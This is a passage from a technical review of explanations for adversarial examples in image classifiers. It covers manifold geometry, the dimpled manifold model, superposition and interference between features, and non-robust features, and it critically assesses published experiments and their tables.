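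*Adversarial training*, the standard defence, trains the network on perturbed images from a small ball around each training image. These balls may cover very little of the tube. Suppose the data lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet in $d$ dimensions, and we place balls of radius $\epsilon$ on a square grid just dense enough to cover the sheet. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's upper bound on the fraction of the tube that the balls fill is then $\pi/d$, which is about 0.6 percent in 500 dimensions and 0.1 percent in 3,072. The unfilled part matters only if the network behaves arbitrarily there, and a trained network may generalize beyond the balls. In their experiments with two parallel sheets, however, adversarially trained networks remained easy to fool, and became easier to fool as codimension increased.

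A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example does not have this problem. If a perturbation $\delta$ is perpendicular to a flat data set, then for every training example $x_i$,

$$\|x+\delta-x_i\|^2 = \|x-x_i\|^2 + \|\delta\|^2.$$

All squared distances grow by the same amount, so the nearest example stays the same. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell confirmed this on two concentric circles. Ordinary networks became less robust as codimension grew, while the nearest-neighbour classifier correctly labelled nearly all of the networks' adversarial examples. Low-dimensional data therefore make adversarial examples possible, but the learning method determines whether they occur.

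They also measured the angle between adversarial perturbations and the directions perpendicular to the circles. The last column of the table gives the share of random perturbations that would fall within the same angle.

| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random perturbations within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | more than 99.9% |

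In low codimension, the networks are clearly more sensitive in directions perpendicular to the data manifold. In codimension 500, random perturbations are perpendicular to the manifold more often than adversarial ones are. So if an adversarial perturbation of a high-dimensional image is nearly perpendicular to the image manifold, that is weak evidence that the network is especially sensitive in those directions.

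### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, picture images as points on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, and the decision boundary as a second sheet. They propose that training actively makes networks sensitive to changes perpendicular to the image sheet. Early in training, the boundary moves close to the image sheet, which they call *clinging*. It then develops shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. If the classes are cats and guacamole, moving any cat image a tiny distance vertically makes the network classify it as guacamole, even though it is still far from real pictures of guacamole. This would explain why the perturbations are small and look like noise.

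The depth of the dimples depends on how steeply the output changes with height. Let $z$ be the height above the image sheet, and suppose the network computes

$$f(x,z) = g\,(z - b(x)),$$

where $b(x)$ is the height of the boundary at position $x$ and $g$ is the steepness. For the outputs on the image sheet ($z=0$) to be 1 and −1, the boundary must lie at heights $-1/g$ and $1/g$. With $g = 10$, the dimples are 0.1 deep, and so a vertical change of just over 0.1 flips the label.

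Shamir and colleagues argue that training favours a large $g$ because the boundary then needs to bend only gently. But on the image sheet the output is $-g\,b(x)$, which must vary by the same amount between the classes whatever $g$ is, so it isn't clear why a steep vertical slope would make the classes easier to learn.

Their simulations show the two phases. The sheet lies at height 0.5 instead of passing through the origin, so every training input has 0.5 as its third coordinate. The weights on that coordinate therefore receive gradients, and training can use them to increase the vertical slope. It can't do this through the unused weights in the setting of Melamed and colleagues. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary dropped during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts.

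To study real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They then compared ordinary adversarial perturbations with ones restricted to directions along the manifold. The first two columns of the table show the length of a perturbation divided by the length of its component along the manifold, so a higher value means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular to the manifold.

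| Data set | Ratio for random perturbations | Ratio for adversarial perturbations | Distance needed along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Perturbations restricted to the perpendicular directions had to be only 1 to 3 percent longer than unrestricted ones. Those restricted to the manifold had to be several times longer, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they changed the image in ways a person could recognise, for example by giving a plane the shape and colours of a bird.

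The distance along the manifold is longer mostly because there are many more directions perpendicular to it. If a network is locally linear, the last column should equal the one before it, and the two are close. Apart from a slight excess on CIFAR-10, the networks were no more sensitive in the average perpendicular direction than in the average direction along the manifold. This supports the general claim that networks respond to changes they should ignore, but not the claim that training makes perpendicular gradients especially steep.

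The approximate manifold is also crude. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, while adversarial perturbations averaged about 0.3. They assume that the directions along the manifold are nearly the same at the image and at its reconstruction.

Leftover initial weights may still contribute, since the weight decay in their MNIST classifier would have shrunk unused weights by only about 1 percent over all of training. But in the linear example, overturning a confident prediction through leftover weights took a perturbation of norm 9, while 0.3 was enough on CIFAR-10. Either later layers amplify the effect of these weights, or something else, such as interference between packed features, adds to the sensitivity.

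### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

An explanation based on unused directions can't account for adversarial examples that never leave the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for adversarial examples both on and off the manifold. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of shape, so they knew the manifold exactly. The nearest point on the manifold to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold almost perpendicularly.

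To find adversarial examples on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues searched over the inputs to the image generator, such as the angle of rotation, instead of over pixels. They found recognizable letters that the network misclassified, although these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Learned generators for handwritten characters and clothing gave similar results. Stutz and colleagues consider these examples ordinary generalization errors, because the data distribution could have produced them. Training on these examples improved accuracy on new images.

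Adversarial examples can occur in high-dimensional data without relying on unused directions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. But they found errors when they searched along the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

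They also proved that this is unavoidable for any classifier with a nonzero error rate. If a fraction $p$ of an $n$-dimensional sphere is classified correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is usually within a few multiples of $1/\sqrt n$ of zero. An error region that covers just 1 percent of the sphere, such as a cap around the north pole, therefore has to reach almost to the equator, where most points are. For $n = 500$ and an error rate of 1 percent, the bound is 0.10.

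In that experiment, the data have 499 dimensions and a codimension of 1, so they are almost the opposite of natural images. With $n = 20$, the same error rate gives a bound of 0.52, and in practice the search found no errors below 100 dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions that real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere and may lie near a structured low-dimensional manifold. Gilmer and colleagues show that adversarial examples can occur without unused directions, but their mechanism is probably weak for data with about 20 dimensions. The mechanism also requires the network to make some errors already. A simpler network with unlimited training data separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples.

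### The inputs a network confidently assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues instead measure the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. They call this set a *perceptual manifold*.

They sample from it by changing images of uniform random noise in small steps until the images pass this threshold, as they did to get noise classified as "cat". After each step, they clip the pixel values to the permitted range. They then compute the participation ratio of the final images from many searches.

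For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where they lowered the threshold to 0.8, it was above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the natural images. They conclude that a network's "cat" region fills so much of the input space that every other image is close to it.

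They support this with a formula. Suppose the region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in $D$ dimensions, and that its centre and another point $x$ are both uniformly random in the unit cube. The difference between the two has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 in every direction. The $D-d$ directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid therefore contribute $(D-d)/6$ to the expected squared distance, and the others contribute only if $x$ lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge:

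$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}^2\big] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2.$$

Here $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. For $D = 3{,}072$ and $d = 20$, the squared distance is about 509, nearly the same as the 512 between two random points. Salvatore and colleagues give a value of about 50 for $d = 3{,}072$ and the radii they chose.

The formula also shows that the size of the region matters at least as much as its dimension. If a full-dimensional ellipsoid has tiny radii, the squared distance is again about 512, although the ellipsoid's participation ratio can still be 3,072. Even a squared distance of 50 is too large to explain adversarial examples, since a perturbation of up to 8/255 per colour value has a squared norm of at most about 3.

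The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because the figure of 10 comes from a collection of photographs and the figure of 3,060 from a search through all possible inputs. People would still recognize a cat after a small enough change to any pixel, so the set of all images that people confidently call cats extends in all 3,072 directions too.

### Few directions inside, many outside

The finding that networks have low-dimensional representations is consistent with class regions that have thousands of dimensions, and can explain them. If a network maps 3,072 input values linearly onto 20 directions, changing the input along any of the other 3,052 leaves the representation and the predicted class unchanged. Each class region therefore extends in more directions when the network uses fewer.

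A high-dimensional class region is compatible with robustness, contrary to what Salvatore and colleagues suggest. For example, a classifier might use only an image's average brightness and be confident that the image is "bright" when the average exceeds 0.6. Its representation has one dimension, while its "bright" region has a participation ratio of about 3,071. The classifier is still very robust. If its answer changes at a brightness of 0.5, an image with an average of 0.7 needs a perturbation of norm 11 to cross that threshold, or a change of 51/255 in every colour value.

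Ignoring a direction and being oversensitive to it have opposite effects on robustness, but the participation ratio can be high in both cases. The linear classifier with leftover weights also has a one-dimensional representation, because its output is a single number. On the training data, that number is the same whether $w_\perp$ is zero or not. So we can't tell which of the two networks we have by measuring how compressed the representations of natural images are.

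### How much of the dimension comes from the sampling?

The participation ratio of 3,060 may mostly reflect the uniform noise from which the search starts. This noise has equal variance in every direction, so $N$ samples of it in $D$ dimensions have a measured participation ratio of about $D/(1+D/N)$. That is 3,063 for the million CIFAR-sized images that Salvatore and colleagues used. Ordinary networks become confident after very small changes to the noise, so the end points have almost the same participation ratio as the starting points.

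Starting the searches from photographs should give a very different estimate of dimension. Adversarial examples lie so close to the original photographs that a collection of them would have nearly the same participation ratio as the originals, about 10 per class. Yet if the network is confident enough in its wrong answers, these images lie in the same "cat" region. Salvatore and colleagues started some searches from natural images, but they used them to measure distance. The distances correlated strongly with those from noise and were slightly shorter. This supports their claim that the regions lie close to most inputs, but not their estimates of dimension. They acknowledge that their search method also affects the samples by pushing pixels towards extreme values.

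The results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, raise the same concern. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images whose similarity to a description was at least 0.6. The participation ratio exceeded 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and was statistically indistinguishable for the meaningless string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". So the measured dimension depends on the model and the search, not on whether the text means anything. Real photographs also typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with simple descriptions, so the region for "bedroom" probably contains hardly any photographs of bedrooms.

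### Does robustness require a lower dimension?

Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional class regions, and tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks that resisted more attacks had lower participation ratios, down to an average of about 250 for the most robust. Their class regions were also farther from random noise, with squared distances of up to about 600, compared with almost zero for ordinary networks. The paper shows these trends in plots, without correlation coefficients. In the most robust networks, the search produced recognizable images for a few of the lowest-dimensional classes. In one network that withstood attacks on 71 percent of test images, the participation ratio for deer was 80, and the search turned noise into something that looked like a deer.

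The two trends are not independent tests, because robustness could cause both the greater distance and the lower measured dimension. In a more robust network, the search has to move farther from the starting noise, so it adds more of the patterns the network associates with the class. This makes the end points more alike and lowers their participation ratio.

Robustness doesn't always come with a large drop in dimension. One network withstood attacks on 43 percent of test images, compared with zero for the ordinary network, but its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of a class region overlapped with those of natural images only slightly more than expected by chance. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have low-dimensional class regions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether reducing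 the dimension would itself make a network more robust.

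## Does interference between packed features explain adversarial examples?

A network can be oversensitive in directions it uses, as well as in directions its training data never use. When a layer holds features in superposition, the interference between them usually stays small because ordinary inputs activate few features at once. But an attacker can change many features slightly, choosing each change so that the false signals they produce in one target feature all have the same sign.

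### How the false signals add up

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which squeezes $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers, the output for feature $i$ before the bias and the ReLU is

$$(W^\top W x)_i = \|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j.$$

If the feature directions have length 1 and don't overlap, only $x_i$ matters, and a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ moves the output by at most $\epsilon$. If they overlap, the strongest perturbation changes every feature in proportion to its overlap with the target. It moves the output by

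$$\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

Suppose the $n$ directions spread evenly over the $m$ dimensions. Their squared lengths add up to $n$, so each dimension gets $n/m$, and $WW^\top$ is $n/m$ times the identity matrix. The sum under the root, $W_i^\top WW^\top W_i$, is then also $n/m$, so packing multiplies the largest possible effect by $\sqrt{n/m}$.

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. The target contributes 1 to the sum of 5 and the other 99 features contribute 4, so a typical overlap is about 0.2. A perturbation of length 0.1 changes the target feature by 0.045 and each of the others by about 0.009, yet it moves the target's output by 0.22. If the limit of 0.1 applies to each feature separately, the output can move by up to 2.1.

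A bias of −0.3 would still remove a false signal of 0.22 from an inactive feature. But an active feature has already passed the threshold, so the attacker can raise or lower its output.

A factor of 2.2 is modest, and overlap increases the effect of random perturbations by the same factor. Interference probably has to build up over several layers to explain why image classifiers are so fragile. Four layers with this factor would multiply a change by 25, but only if the false signals line up at every layer and the ReLUs don't remove them.

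### Interventions in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested the mechanism with perturbations of up to 10 percent of the average input's length. Gradient search worked badly on very sparse inputs, because a ReLU that outputs zero passes back no gradient, so they calculated the strongest perturbation for each feature and used whichever did the most damage. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More data wouldn't remove this weakness, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse inputs even with unlimited data. But Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

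Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions to test whether superposition and robustness affect each other. To vary superposition, they trained 30 models with features active on between 10 and 100 percent of inputs. Under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. Under a one-step gradient attack, vulnerability also rose with features per dimension, except for a marked dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

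The formula doesn't predict this dip. For 40 features in 20 opposite pairs, it gives a factor of $\sqrt2$, the same as for any other 40 evenly spread directions. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements are more vulnerable than others with the same number of features. One reason could be that the overlap within a pair is negative, so raising one feature can't make its partner look active, although it can still suppress the partner's output.

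To vary robustness, they trained models on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one pair, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had also reduced superposition with adversarial training, but eliminating it required perturbations 80 percent as long as the inputs.

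Neither intervention completely isolates superposition. Making features rarer changes the test inputs as well as the network, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it. Adversarial training improves robustness directly, so the drop in superposition could be a side effect. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

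### A task with known answers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, turned the toy model into a classifier. Each input value is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input linearly to $m$ numbers, then computes a score for each class. The correct answer is easy to recalculate after a perturbation, so the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

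When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it represented the classes as perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The table shows the percentage of inputs that networks classified correctly under attack, by number of classes per dimension.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
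|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

More classes may also make the task harder, but that can't explain the whole decline, because accuracy under attack was much higher with ten classes in five dimensions (87.2 percent) than with eight classes in two dimensions (11.1 percent).

Let $w_c$ be the direction from which the network reads the score of class $c$. The strongest perturbation for moving an input from class $s$ to class $t$ changes the evidence for each class $c$ roughly in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$. Suppose $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = (0,1)$. If a third class has direction $(1,1)$, it overlaps equally with both, and changing its evidence doesn't help to turn class 1 into class 2. If it has direction $(1,-1)$, lowering its evidence helps a lot. Both cases have three classes in two dimensions, so the arrangement of the directions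 matters as well as the amount of packing.

The attacks found by search pointed close to the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems that overlap causes the vulnerability. In a linear network, the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so a gradient-based attack would follow it whether or not the classes overlapped. The control with perpendicular classes is much better evidence.

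Stevinson and colleagues also used this task to study *attack transfer*, where a perturbation made for one network fools another. If the directions in one network are a rotated copy of those in another, they overlap in the same way, so the same perturbation is strongest against both. They varied the correlations in the training data to control how similar the networks' arrangements were. When the inputs were independent, networks from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and 5 percent of attacks transferred. When classes came in correlated pairs, 33 percent did. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

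### Image classifiers

Nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in for superposition. They took ResNet18 networks that others had trained on ImageNet, either normally or against adversarial perturbations of three sizes. For each network, they trained autoencoders that could use 8, 16 or 32 dictionary entries per activation vector. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

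They interpret this as less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. A simpler explanation is that the robust networks use fewer features per input. An autoencoder restricted to eight entries can represent five active features well but not fifty, even if all the features are perpendicular.

They also counted the active dictionary entries for 100,000 ordinary images and for adversarial versions of them:

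| Part of ResNet18 | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, the multi-step attack activated 2.8 times as many entries as the ordinary images did. Gorton and Lewis's first published plot exaggerated the differences because of a bug, which they corrected on 15 September 2025. The increase is consistent with attacks working by activating many features slightly. However, an autoencoder may also need more entries for any activation vector that is unusually large or unlike those it was trained on. Comparing the attacks with random noise of the same size would help rule this out.

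Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlap directly, though only in the last layer. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow bottleneck layer inserted before the class scores. For each successful attack, they computed how much the perturbation pushed towards each of the other classes and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions.

| Bottleneck width | Mean overlap | Correlation with prediction | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
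|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

The overlaps clearly shape the attacks. In one example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". But reducing the overlap hardly made the networks more robust. After the attack, networks with a width of 2 still correctly classified about 20 percent of the images they had originally classified correctly, compared with only about 15 percent for networks with a width of 10.

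Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur, rose from 50.2 to 77.2 percent as the bottleneck widened, so Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability isn't just due to a lack of capacity. However, the same numbers show that overlap between class directions isn't its main cause either. The attack may have been too strong to reveal a difference, or the harmful interference may lie in earlier layers, which the bottleneck doesn't control.

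Without a bottleneck, strong weight decay had a similar effect on the attacks. As Stevinson and colleagues increased it twentyfold, the number of directions that held 95 percent of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that weight decay may make networks more vulnerable. But Melamed and colleagues argued that it should make networks more robust, because it shrinks leftover weights in unused directions. Both effects could be real, and we can't use the correlation to determine which is larger, because it only describes the shape of attacks.

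### When adversarial training adds features

If interference is the main cause of adversarial examples, one might expect adversarial training to always reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this with their count of effective features, which measures how evenly a network's activity spreads over the entries of a sparse autoencoder. They adversarially trained fully connected and convolutional networks, including ResNet-18, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with perturbations of increasing size.

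Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to 100 percent in tasks with two classes and reduced it by up to 60 percent in tasks with ten. The change also depended on network size. On MNIST, networks with 8 hidden neurons lost features in every task, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop some.

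In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. At a quarter of the network's width, the gain in the late layers disappeared. But the pattern has exceptions. With three classes, mild adversarial training often raised the count and stronger training lowered it. Some two-class networks also had fewer features than three-class ones. Each experiment used only three random seeds.

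The results for ResNet18 seem to contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, but the two stand-ins measure different things. Consider two layers of 512 neurons in which all features are perpendicular and equally used, and an autoencoder with one entry per feature that can use eight entries per input:

| Features in the layer | Active per input | Effective features | Squared length the autoencoder loses |
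|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | Up to 60% |
| 400 | 5 | 400 | 0 |

If adversarial training turned the first layer into the second, the number of effective features would rise twentyfold while the autoencoder's error fell to zero. Gorton and Lewis would infer less superposition from the lower error, and Bereska and colleagues would infer more from the higher number of features, although neither layer has any. Neither measure captures whether feature directions overlap, which is one of the two conditions that define superposition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). The other is that a decoder can still recover each feature with limited error.

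The results might also agree because ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is hard enough for ResNet18 to lose features under adversarial training, as the smaller networks did on ten-class tasks. Measuring both quantities on the same networks would show which explanation is right. Both quantities also depend on how well an autoencoder finds a network's features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

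Even if adversarial training adds overlapping features, interference could still cause adversarial examples, because the network might arrange the features so that their overlap does less harm, or become more robust for unrelated reasons. Bereska and colleagues leave open whether interference is the cause, but their results count against the claim that more robust networks always have fewer features to pack.

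### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct label but that a small perturbation can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns, so an attacker can change its answer without people noticing a difference in the image.

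Adversarial examples can occur even when features don't overlap. Suppose an input has 100 values, each equal to $0.2y$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1. A classifier that adds up the values and predicts the sign of the sum is right 97.7 percent of the time, because the sum has mean $20y$ and standard deviation 10. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.4 against the label, which is less than half the standard deviation of the noise, the mean becomes $-20y$ and accuracy drops to 2.3 percent. As with interference, many small changes add up, but here each changed value is real evidence about the label.

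The most striking evidence for this account comes from training on mislabelled adversarial examples. Researchers perturb a photograph of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, label it "cat", and train a new network on many such images. Although the labels look wrong to people, the new network learns to classify ordinary photographs correctly.

The example with 100 values shows why. Suppose the attacker takes an input with label −1, raises every value by 0.4 and changes the label to 1. The values then average 0.2 and the input is statistically identical to a genuine input with label 1, so a new network learns the correct rule from it.

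Gorton and Lewis argue that interference can explain this too, because the perturbations combine features that are useful in themselves. Their argument works only in part. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, a fifth of the strongest perturbation's squared length lies on the target feature itself, and a new network could learn the correct rule from that. The other four fifths lie on features that merely overlap with the target, and these would help the new network only if they tend to occur with the target in ordinary images. They may, because Elhage and colleagues found that features that occur together sometimes end up side by side. But the account of Ilyas and colleagues predicts the result without this assumption.

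Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to pack. In the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, he multiplied 30 features by 6, calling them robust, and the other 70 by 0.2, calling them non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity he tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, ordinary training dropped none.

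However, the design almost guarantees this outcome. At a sparsity of 0.9, the attacker could use perturbations of length about 0.9, enough to overwhelm any of the weak features, which never exceeded 0.2. The toy model also reconstructs its inputs instead of predicting labels, so it has no features that are fragile yet predictive in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi acknowledges that his version is an approximation. The experiment shows that adversarial training removes features too weak to survive the attack, but not that such features make image classifiers vulnerable.

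### What would separate the two accounts?

Both accounts predict that attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that correlations in the data lead networks to arrange their features in the same way. Both accounts also predict that robust networks lose some accuracy on ordinary images, because they have to give up useful patterns in the first account and the capacity that packing provides in the second. Neither observation is therefore evidence for one account over the other.

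Explanations of adversarial examples differ on whether a feature is fragile in itself or because of how a network represents it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that determine the answer. Their synthetic task supports this, because only 5 percent of attacks transferred between networks with different feature arrangements, even though the labels depended on the same evidence in every network. If the attacks had simply reversed fragile patterns in the data, they should have transferred to every network that used those patterns.

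Researchers could run a similar test on photographs by training several networks on the same images, making them arrange their features differently, and checking whether attacks still transfer. Stevinson and colleagues found that transformers pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck arranged the ten classes differently in each run. If attacks transferred well between such networks, the arrangement of the classes couldn't be the reason. Each network would need its own pretraining run, because otherwise the networks would share their earlier layers, and interference in those layers could also make attacks transfer.

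Another test is to identify the features that an attack changes and check what they mean in ordinary photographs. An attack towards "cat" exploits fragile evidence if it mostly raises features that make "cat" more likely in those photographs, and interference if it mostly raises features that have nothing to do with cats but overlap with the network's direction for "cat".

Sparse autoencoders may be good enough for this test. Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activations of attacked images with autoencoder reconstructions at four layers of a CLIP vision transformer, one layer at a time. Accuracy rose from 0 to only 1 or 2 percent at the first three of these layers and 11 percent at the last. Most attacks still worked after reconstruction, so the dictionary entries must carry enough of the attack's change to the activations to fool the network.
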